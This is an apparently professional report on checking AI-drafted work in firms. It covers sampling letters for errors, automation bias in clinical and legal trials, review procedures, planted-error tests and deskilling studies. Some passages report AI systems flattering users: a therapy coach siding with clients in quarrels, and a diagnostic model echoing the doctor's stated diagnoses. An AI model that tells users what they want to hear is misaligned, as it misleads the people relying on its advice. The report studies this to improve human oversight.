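When a firm sends many letters, the sample size it needs hardly depends on the exact number. A sample of 299 is about 10% of 3,000 letters but only 1% of 30,000, so high-volume firms gain most from sampling. A firm that sends 400 letters a year would need to read about 210 of them to rule out an error rate of 1%, even if its reviewers missed no errors.

A more accurate tool may not reduce the errors in a firm's advice. In Lijo's model, reviewers spend less time checking a more accurate tool's drafts, so the share that go out with an error stays the same until the tool is so accurate that reviewers stop checking altogether. The firm gets faster work of the same quality. If it wants fewer errors, it can make checking easier, for instance by linking every figure in a letter to its source page.

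### What the arithmetic leaves out

An estimate of the average loss can miss rare but very large losses. If one in every 100 errors in the routine letters caused a client to miss a deadline and lose £500,000, the average loss per error would rise from £400 to about £5,400. The expected loss that review prevents would rise from £2.40 to about £32 per letter, so reading every letter would be worth the cost. Yet a sample of 299 letters would have only about a 3% chance of including one of these errors. The firm has to find such risks by thinking through what could go wrong and looking at past claims against similar firms.

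The firm cannot sensibly put a money value on some harms, such as wrongful deportation, so it needs fixed rules for them. One such rule could be that a solicitor reads every letter affecting a client's right to remain in the country. Lonkar similarly recommends separate error limits for critical items in financial documents, such as amounts and account identifiers, so that a good average score cannot make up for errors in those items.

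Errors may also fall mainly on one group of clients. An overall error rate of 1% could mean 0.5% for nine clients in ten and 5.5% for the rest, perhaps because the tool makes more mistakes with notes of interviews held through an interpreter. A random sample of 299 letters would include about 30 to the second group, and finding no errors in those 30 would rule out only error rates above about 10%. The firm would have to sample that group more heavily to discover the problem.

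Measuring loss in pounds adds to the unfairness. A £400 error counts the same for a large company as for a tenant who then cannot pay her rent, and clients with small sums at stake get the least review. This is a good reason to treat vulnerability as a separate criterion, as the SRA does.

The calculation also treats errors as independent, but software can repeat one fault across many clients. In a fictional example from the SRA's guidance, which doesn't involve AI, a conveyancing firm used a detailed template to advise clients on new leases from one housing developer. The developer changed its standard terms, but nobody updated the template, and the firm's six paralegals did not understand that they needed to read the leases too. The supervising partner looked at their current work only when one of them asked about a difficult point, and she did not investigate when the first clients complained.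 The fault went unnoticed for more than five years. The firm compensated the clients, and a disciplinary tribunal fined it £15,000.

Even a very small random sample would probably have exposed this fault, because it affected every client whose lease had the new terms. If a reviewer had a 60% chance of noticing it in each letter, independently of the others, the chance of missing it in all five letters of a sample would be 1% (0.4^5). Checking five letters at £15 each would cost £75. If the firm sent 100 faulty letters a month and each cost a client £400, each month the fault went unnoticed would cost clients £40,000.

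But the reviewer has to compare the letter with the lease. A reviewer who compares it with the template instead will miss any error in the template, however many letters they read. A firm whose AI tool drafts from standard documents faces the same risk, so its reviewers should regularly check those documents against current law and the client's own papers.

A sample is also less informative than its size suggests when documents share a template, because they can repeat the same fault. Lonkar warns against treating such documents as independent observations. If 300 letters come from only 20 of a firm's several hundred templates, the firm has tested 20 templates, and finding no fault in any of them rules out only a fault rate above about 14% among its templates. The firm should spread the sample across templates and draw a new sample whenever the template, the law or the model changes. After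 even a single complaint, it should also search for every other letter that used the same wording.

### Letting software choose which cases to read

Reviewers who check a random sample spend most of their time on drafts that are fine. Some firms therefore use software to pick out the drafts most likely to be wrong. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system at Grow Therapy, an American company whose AI coach talks to therapy clients between sessions. The system covered 352,649 conversations over ten months.

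A second language model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety. Clinicians then read a subset, giving priority to safety incidents. They are more likely to read low-scoring or unusually long conversations, and they also read a random sample of conversations that the software did not flag. Clinicians rated flagged conversations as lower quality about four times as often as unflagged ones.

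They also found patterns the company could fix. The safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted its thresholds. The coach was also siding with clients in their quarrels, partly because it had access to too much of what they had said about them earlier. The company gave the model less of the earlier conversation, and later tests showed an improvement.

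The fourfold difference shows that the flags are useful, but not how many poor conversations they miss. That depends on the share of conversations the software flags. Scult and colleagues do not report this share, or the share that the clinicians read. If the software flagged 10% of conversations, these would contain only about 31% of the poor ones (0.1 × 4 ÷ (0.1 × 4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.31). It would have to flag 20% to include half of them. The paper does not compare the system with other ways of choosing cases. Three of its five authors work for Grow Therapy. The coach refers questions about diagnosis and medication to the client's therapist, so it avoids much of the judgement that regulated advice requires.

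Staff should still check some unflagged cases, because some kinds of error never trigger a flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of American food-benefit payments. Even when the software flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the study's target. Adding ordinary review raised the number to 27. A firm that uses flags should reserve some review time for unflagged files picked at random, and use the results to estimate how many errors the flags miss.

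## Review drafts so that errors are caught

The break-even calculations assumed that a reviewer finds 60% of material errors. A firm's own rate may differ, because it depends on how long the reviewer has, what they know about the client and whether they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined New York's court rules and bar guidance, which tell lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully. He found no body of evidence on how likely that review is to catch errors in legal work. Most of the useful experiments come from medicine.

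### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

One cause of automation bias is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An adviser who opens a draft recommending that the pension client merge her two pensions will probably search the file for reasons to merge them.

Long runs of correct output also make reviewers less watchful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to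 19.8%. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that run from the effect of the wrong suggestions themselves. But real tools produce much longer runs. If a tool makes material errors in 2% of letters, a reviewer will read an average of 49 good letters before each bad one.

Fluent writing is a plausible third cause, though the same review found no direct test of it among the studies it covered. A *Nature Medicine* paper by Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026, comes closer to testing it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Xu's department, says nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and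 reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Doctors' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, but medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. A firm should therefore be wary of giving review to its most junior staff, and even more wary of treating a client's approval as a check.

Time pressure makes it harder to review drafts well. In the Los Angeles debt cases, Worledge and colleagues estimate that court attorneys spend about four minutes on a file that averages 55 pages, or less than five seconds a page. Nobody can check a document independently at that speed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

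### The Qazi trial and the objection to it

Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI would still follow its mistakes. Their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources.

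The researchers gave 22 of the doctors recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other 22 received the recommendations unaltered. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported and opposed each one, for their final diagnosis and for the next steps they proposed. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

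The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The effect on the altered cases was probably larger than the difference between these averages, because the 73.3% also covers three cases with sound advice. If the group did as well as the controls on those three, it averaged only about 62% on the others (2 × 73.3 − 84.9 = 61.7). NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may never have seen the planted errors. Since everyone had the training, the trial could not test whether it helped, but a serious problem remained despite it.

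Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information would mislead doctors, whatever its source. The trial cannot test this objection because both groups received their advice from ChatGPT. A better design would add a group that received the same wrong recommendations presented as a senior colleague's opinion. The objection would hold if those doctors scored just as badly, whereas a better score would mean that doctors were deferring to ChatGPT in particular.

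The trial also lacked a group that received no advice, so the gap between 84.9% and 73.3% combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. If doctors working alone would have scored 73% on these cases, the flawed mixture would have left them no worse off. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a separate simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did include a no-advice baseline, and wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it. Wrong advice from AI therefore reduces accuracy, though a colleague's wrong advice might reduce it just as much.

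The right remedy depends on why reviewers miss errors in AI drafts. If they overtrust machines in particular, training about AI and clear labels on AI drafts should help. If any confident wrong answer misleads them, a second reviewer who reads the first reviewer's comments before the file will make the same mistakes.

Qazi's team later tested warning signals in a 2026 trial with 72 doctors. Other experiments on AI advice show that people who are told a system makes mistakes follow fewer of its wrong suggestions, but can still make more errors than people who work without it. Reviewers also can't tell from a general warning where to look.

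Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no discernible difference between the notes of specialists who had help from a chatbot and the notes of those who did not. The doctors were evidently not copying the AI's assessments wholesale, but the similarity does not show that they would have caught a wrong assessment.

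### Whether to read the AI's answer first

If anchoring is a problem, the obvious remedy is for professionals to form a view before they see the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. One group read the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using conventional resources, then gave the AI their answers and read its analysis. They could then revise their answers.

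Doctors averaged 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second, compared with 75% for the answers they wrote before consulting it. The three-point gap could easily be due to chance, because Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a ten-point gap. The AI-first group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

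This result seems to favour reading the AI's answer first, but the AI alone averaged 87% on these cases, so doctors who relied on it usually got sound advice. In Xu's skin experiment, where the AI was sometimes wrong, people who saw its recommendation first deferred to it more. Doctors did too, particularly when it came with an explanation. The two results are compatible because deferring to a good tool raises the average score but also lets its rare errors through. Reviewers are there to catch those errors, so a firm should have them form a view before they read the AI's answer, even if their average score stays the same.

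Writing down a view first added only about a minute to cases that took ten or eleven minutes, or about a minute and a half when Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

The trial by Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the doctor's diagnoses. Its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of sampled cases when it had not seen them, and in 48% when it had, even though it was told to disregard them. An adviser who types "I think she should keep the guarantee" into the tool will probably get agreement, which is only weak evidence that the adviser is right. Reviewers should write down their view somewhere the AI cannot read it.

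According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies similarly found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician and the AI worked in sequence.

Firms often send professionals the cases in which the AI has low confidence, with the AI's answer attached. The professional should instead receive the file and the reason for escalation first, and see the AI's answer only after forming a view. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the model had got wrong. The model's help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant. People who saw the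 model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

### AI alone, the professional alone and both together

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, though people working with AI beat people working alone by 0.64. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, and *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which an AI system outperformed people and adding their input made the results worse.

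The experiments in that analysis are now old, and newer trials have had more varied results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnoses. Everett and colleagues then tested a system built for collaboration, using the same cases and scoring, and found a much larger gain. They credit the system's design, although their doctors also had more experience with AI.

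Two other experiments found that people and AI together did better than either alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI teammates and could switch to an AI's answer. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care written by doctors, by AI, and by doctors revising an AI draft.

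| Task and measure | Professional or person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example from the 2024 meta-analysis: accuracy | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosis, Goh and colleagues: median score | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis, Everett and colleagues: average score | 75% | 87% | 82% to 85% |
| Checking the last payment date and time limit on a debt, Worledge and colleagues: accuracy | 78% | 87% | 88% |
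| Answering questions, *AI, Take the Wheel*: accuracy | Just over a third | About 75%, choosing the best AI for each question in hindsight | 81.7% |
| Explaining end-of-life care: estimated share of ratings of 4 or more | 64.6% | 53.3% | 85.4% |

People working with AI did best where they could add something the AI lacked or easily check its output. A doctor revising a letter about end-of-life care can improve its tone and correct medical errors. In the debt cases, students could read the cited passage. They did better than the AI alone on six of the seven legal requirements, but only by one to three percentage points, which could be due to chance. In the diagnosis trials, doctors had less to add because the AI already had the whole written case and there was no patient to examine or question.

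*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) makes this point with a mathematical model. A person who weighs the evidence perfectly always does at least as well with AI as the person or the AI would alone, and does better unless the AI's evidence already contains everything the person knows. Real people weigh the evidence badly. The workers in the paper's data gained 21 percentage points from AI help, but they gave its advice only about a quarter of the weight it should have had.

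An overall accuracy figure can also hide how many errors reviewers catch. The AI tool barely changed students' accuracy in judging whether the amount requested matched the original complaint. Yet students with the tool found 17 of 18 mismatches, while those without it found 11. Students with the tool also rejected slightly more of the sound claims, which cancelled out most of the gain in overall accuracy. Students found only three of the six defects in the chain of ownership, with or without AI. A firm should measure separately how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct drafts they spoil.

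The medical evidence is still thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. In the two that measured overall diagnosis and management scores, doctors with AI scored about five points higher than doctors without it, but the likely range for a new setting ran from 32 points lower to 41 points higher. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks, which leave out much of a real consultation.

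### When review makes good work worse

Review lowers quality when the reviewer spoils more correct drafts than they fix incorrect ones. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were truthful or deceptive, with advice from a model that was right 90% of the time. They were right 76% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every prediction.

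As the break-even calculations showed, the errors reviewers introduce matter more as tools improve. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of a tool's errors and wrongly changes 3% of its correct drafts. If the tool gets 90 of 100 drafts right, the reviewer corrects six and spoils about three. If it gets 98 right, the reviewer corrects about one and still spoils about three. Review would then make the average draft worse, unless the errors it removed were much more serious than the ones it introduced.

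Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors applied this argument to medicine in an August 2026 *JAMA* essay. They think AI working alone could be ready for some clinical tasks by 2030 and that doctors who check it are likely to make its results worse, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They rely partly on the 2024 meta-analysis, in which adding a person helped where people were better than AI and hurt where AI was better. Two of the co-authors have a commercial interest, since Neal Khosla runs an AI health company and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

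John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that doctors must stay in the loop and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an emergency department to leave them to a language model (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). His argument is about what patients want and doesn't show that doctors make diagnoses more accurate. The essay's own caveats weaken its case more than Whyte's argument does. Most of its evidence comes from simulated examinations, and a few recent studies still found that doctors matched or beat AI, including on cases with unusual features.

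The essay's argument is strongest for tasks in which the reviewer sees the same documents as the AI and has no better way of judging them. It's much weaker for the pension letter, because the adviser can phone the client and learn that her husband's illness has got worse, which no model could find in the file. As models improve, a firm should ask reviewers to spend less time second-guessing the analysis and more time on facts the system didn't have. It should also require reviewers to give a reason, with a source, before they change a draft on a point the tool usually gets right. None of these trials tested that requirement, but it targets the changes that make drafts worse.

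### A review procedure in six steps

The evidence supports some steps much better than others, and none of these experiments tested all six together.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Write down a view before reading the draft | Tested with doctors: seeing AI advice first increased deference, but answering first did not raise average scores |
| Open the sources | Tested with law students, as part of a complete system |
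| Check facts about the client separately | Advised only |
| List what the draft should contain, then look for each item | Tested on AI reviewers, with partial success |
| Plant known errors | Tested as a way to measure review, not to improve it |
| Limit the volume per reviewer | Advised, with indirect support |

Before opening the draft, the adviser reads the client's fact-find and the two schemes' terms and writes a provisional recommendation in two or three lines. She should add the fact most likely to change her mind. If the draft differs from her recommendation, she goes back to the file to settle the point. This is too slow for a routine debt letter, but it suits any advice that needs case-by-case review.

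She then opens each source the draft relies on and reads the relevant passage. The Los Angeles system makes this quick. It extracts quotations from the court file and uses ordinary software to confirm that each one appears there before it writes its recommendation. The reviewer sees the quotation highlighted in the original document. Worledge and colleagues designed it this way because earlier studies found that free-form explanations increase over-reliance, while explanations that people can check against evidence reduce it. Their trial compared the whole system with no system, so it cannot show how much the citations contributed.

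An instruction to check AI output has to be specific. Williams describes an American case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations even though the firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. A busy lawyer can't judge how much checking is enough from "verify the output", but can from "open every cited case and read the paragraph relied on", and a supervisor can see whether that was done.

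Citations don't help with facts about the client, so the reviewer has to check those against the original records. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes. They verified at least one failure in 31.3% of 565 notes, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for consultations that had taken place by telephone, an error that a doctor would not notice from the note alone. For the pension letter, the adviser should confirm the client's income, health and marital status from her own documents, or by asking her, rather than rely on the tool's summary.

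Omissions are the hardest errors to find. Williams argues that reviewing a document is never enough to find them, because nothing in it points to what is missing and the reviewer would have to redo the work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

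Listing what a draft should contain before reviewing it can help catch omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox and colleagues removed single facts from medical notes and asked AI models to find the faulty notes. Models that only looked for problems could not reliably tell notes with omissions from complete ones. They did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. Even so, the better of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

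People may have less trouble than software in spotting omissions, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught them about as often as factual errors. The method should suit people anyway, because writing a list takes far less time than redoing the work, so Williams's objection is too strong for facts already in the file. The adviser can write the list while forming her first view. It would include the guaranteed income, any exit charges, the mortgage, the health of the client and her husband, and what each scheme pays when the client dies. The list won't reveal a court decision or tax rule that the adviser has never heard of, and finding those still takes independent research.

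The firm can measure the catch rate with the ICO's "mystery shopping" method, by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewer finds. About a third of the planted errors should be omissions, and someone has to check that each omitted fact appears nowhere else in the draft. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 44% of their attempts failed, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The firm should also mix in drafts that it knows to be correct, so that it can count how many the reviewer spoils. Litvak's test did not include such drafts. A person outside the review team must keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that remain before a letter goes to a client.

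A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer finds 24 of 40 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 74%. The definition of an error also has to stay the same between tests. In the audit of AI scribes, changing only the instructions to the AI models that checked possible errors moved the share they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A firm that rewrites its marking guide between tests could easily mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in its reviewers' performance.

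The catch rate can then help set the limit on each reviewer's workload. Reading a file takes time with or without AI. The time savings that Worledge and colleagues report imply that students spent a little over four minutes on a case's seven requirements with the AI tool and nearly six without it. Courts already average about four minutes without the tool. A court that kept its present staffing could use the tool to do the work properly, but one that cut review time by another quarter would probably lose much of the benefit.

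There is no tested workload limit for human reviewers. Lijo measured how effort affected an AI reviewer checking briefs that each contained nine figures. The reviewer caught 32% of the faulty briefs when it could look up one figure, 48% when it could look up three, and all of them when it could look up nine. A firm can run a similar test on its own staff by planting errors in drafts on light and heavy days and counting how many they catch. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors at 15 letters a day and 40% at 25. At 25, the reviewer handles two-thirds more letters but misses two and a half times as many errors.

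## Keep professionals able to judge the work

To catch errors, reviewers rely on skills that most professionals learned by doing routine work themselves. An adviser who has written 200 pension letters knows to mention any guaranteed income, and notices when a draft leaves it out. Once software writes the letters, experienced advisers may lose that skill and trainees may never learn it.

Loss of skill, often called *deskilling*, can appear within months, and practice may restore the lost skill. A trainee who never learned to write the letter has no earlier skill to restore, and the firm may find out only years later, when it promotes her to review drafts. Firms also have a weak incentive to prevent this, because automation saves money immediately and a trainee may take her skills to a competitor. Daniel Schwarcz, the Minnesota law professor behind several of the trials described earlier, said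 in a May 2026 American Arbitration Association podcast, *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, that many law firms don't care about their lawyers' long-term development. He admitted this was a little cynical.

Even a moderate loss of skill is expensive. In the earlier pension example, a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45% would raise the expected cost of missed errors from £480 to £660 per case. The override log would contain fewer corrections, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in the tool.

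### Detection rates at four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It ran only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations unaided. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

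The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that AI had deskilled clinicians.

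A comparison of two periods can't show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Different patients or busier doctors could have lowered the detection rate. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. The detection rate for advanced adenomas, which matter most for cancer, hardly changed, though these were too rare for the study to rule out a modest fall in the number found per examination.

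If AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when software was helping, and another in which doctors detected fewer breast cancers when they expected software to help. They also argue, when dismissing other trends over time, that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. If so, a lapse of attention is more likely than a loss of knowledge. Retraining would do little for a doctor who knows how to look but has stopped looking carefully, and monitoring her results might do more.

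In the same study, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. Compared with unaided examinations in the same months, the software seemed to raise detection by about three points, but the rate was still below the 28.4% that doctors had achieved before it was introduced. A firm that compares AI with staff who have used it for months may overstate the tool's benefit in the same way. It should measure how well staff work unaided before it introduces the tool.

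### Later studies of colonoscopy

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half its examination rooms. Across 4,712 matched examinations, doctors' detection without AI did not decline, and those who had already been good at finding adenomas seemed to get better. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring, but noted that the research team included developers of the software.

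A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out, however, that in the same data doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter attributes this to the software drawing doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. The researchers matched patients instead of randomising them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the concern also applies to advice. A reviewer whose software highlights doubtful citations may spend her time on those and overlook a missing guarantee.

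The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
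|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. They still seemed better afterwards, but that gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The experienced doctors showed no significant change, but the margin of error allows for a fall of about five points, so the result does not firmly contradict the Polish one.

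Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software before their final test, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The harm may therefore fade when people stop using AI, but that would not help a firm whose reviewers use it every day.

### The Minnesota trial

All of these doctors already knew how to do the work. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (April 2026), by Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz, reports a randomised trial of people who were learning something new. About 100 second- and third-year law students worked on an obscure question about restrictions attached to personal property. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes the four tasks.

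| Task | Time limit | AI-exposed group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo setting out the law from five sources | 75 minutes | AI | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a second memo applying the law to new facts | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | AI | AI |

The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. The researchers told students to upload the sources and ask it to state the rule. Students were then to read the sources themselves, check the answer and ask the AI about anything unclear. The researchers predicted that these students would do worse once they could no longer use the AI, because they would have thought less about the material.

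The prediction was wrong. The AI group wrote their first memos faster, and those memos were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They did no worse on the multiple-choice questions and wrote better second memos, though Minnesota Law gives no figure for that improvement. Schwarcz told Law360 that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer" (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*).

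Students had their first memo in front of them when they wrote the second, so the AI group was working from better notes. Schwarcz says the group's later advantage disappears after controlling for the quality of the first memo, and he concludes that AI had helped students understand the law, but better notes would produce the same pattern. The multiple-choice questions are a better test of understanding because students answered them without notes, and those results showed only that AI did no harm.

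A reader of *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (Leiter Reports, 2026) objected that the control group had too little time to absorb the sources. A co-author of the paper replied that the packet was only 12 pages and that the control group used 69 of its 75 minutes on average, which he took to mean that the limit was adequate. An average so close to the limit could equally mean that many students ran out of time. The trial may therefore show that AI with checking beats hurried reading, which is still useful to know because lawyers often have to hurry.

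In the last task, everyone revised their memos with AI, and weak memos improved while strong ones got worse. Schwarcz guesses that students, tired near the end of a three-hour session, accepted small wording changes that made careful sentences less precise. Some of this pattern could be a statistical effect, because memos that score very high or low partly by luck tend to score closer to the average the next time. No group revised without AI, so the trial can't show how much of the decline AI caused. A firm can still take the simple precaution of having the writer compare the two versions line by line before accepting the AI's edits.

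### When to use AI in a task and in a career

The Polish and Minnesota results can both be right, because AI did different jobs in them. In Poland the software did the noticing, which was the skill the researchers then measured. In Minnesota it explained unfamiliar law, and the students still had to check the explanation and apply it. The time spans also differ. A student can learn more about one legal question from three hours with AI and still might become worse at reading cases after three years of using it. Schwarcz says there are no data yet on such long-term effects and regards them as the biggest risk.

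Within a task, this suggests using AI early to explain the material, but consulting it on the decision only after the professional has made her own. A trainee working on the pension case could ask the tool how guaranteed annuity rates work and check its explanation against the scheme's terms. She would then write down her own view before opening the AI's draft, as in the review procedure. This takes longer than editing the draft, but she practises the judgement she will later need as a reviewer.

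The evidence on how the risk varies over a career is weaker. Schwarcz bans AI for his first-year students and gives them closed-book exams, but wants them to learn to use it in their second and third years. He thinks lawyers must learn to spot ambiguity and test an argument before they can question an AI's answer, but he says he has no empirical evidence for this. He also expects senior lawyers to be at less risk because they already have these skills. The Polish result, if AI caused it, counts against that, because decades of experience did not protect those doctors.

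These trials also don't show what happens to people who never learn to work unaided. The Minnesota students had completed at least a year of law school, and even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. Until a study follows real beginners for several years, letting them learn mainly by editing AI drafts is a risk. A firm can reduce that risk by having trainees draft each type of letter unaided until they meet the firm's usual standard, and only then giving them the AI tool for that type.

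### Practice and assessment without AI

Training bodies have started to respond. Minnesota's closed-book exams, for example, test people without tools. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on using AI safely. According to Pedersen and colleagues, it also covers doctors' reluctance to use the software. After the Polish study, experts quoted by The Decoder called for performance monitoring and regular practice without AI.

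Regular practice without AI may not be enough to preserve doctors' skills. In the second period, the Polish doctors did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without AI, and their unaided detection rate still fell. In the Japanese centre, where half of the rooms had no AI, the rate did not fall. Neither study compared doctors who alternated between working with and without AI with doctors who always used it, so neither shows whether alternating helps. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised trials in which doctors alternate.

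Unaided practice takes little time for a firm that writes letters. In the earlier example, AI saved an adviser an average of 13 minutes per letter. If she writes 200 letters a year and does one in ten unaided, she gives up a little over four hours a year. In medicine, a patient examined on a practice day might lose the benefit of AI. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals in which AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. Practising on closed files or recorded examinations avoids this problem. Trainees can rotate through types of case that software now handles in live work, and a supervisor can choose files with a known trap.

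A firm can check whether reviewers' skills are slipping by repeating the planted-error test every six or twelve months with the AI's checking aids switched off. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45%, it needs roughly 170 planted errors in each round. If ten reviewers share these, the firm can judge the team, but 17 errors each are far too few to judge any one person. Each round should use new drafts of equal difficulty, because a change in difficulty could also change the catch rate.

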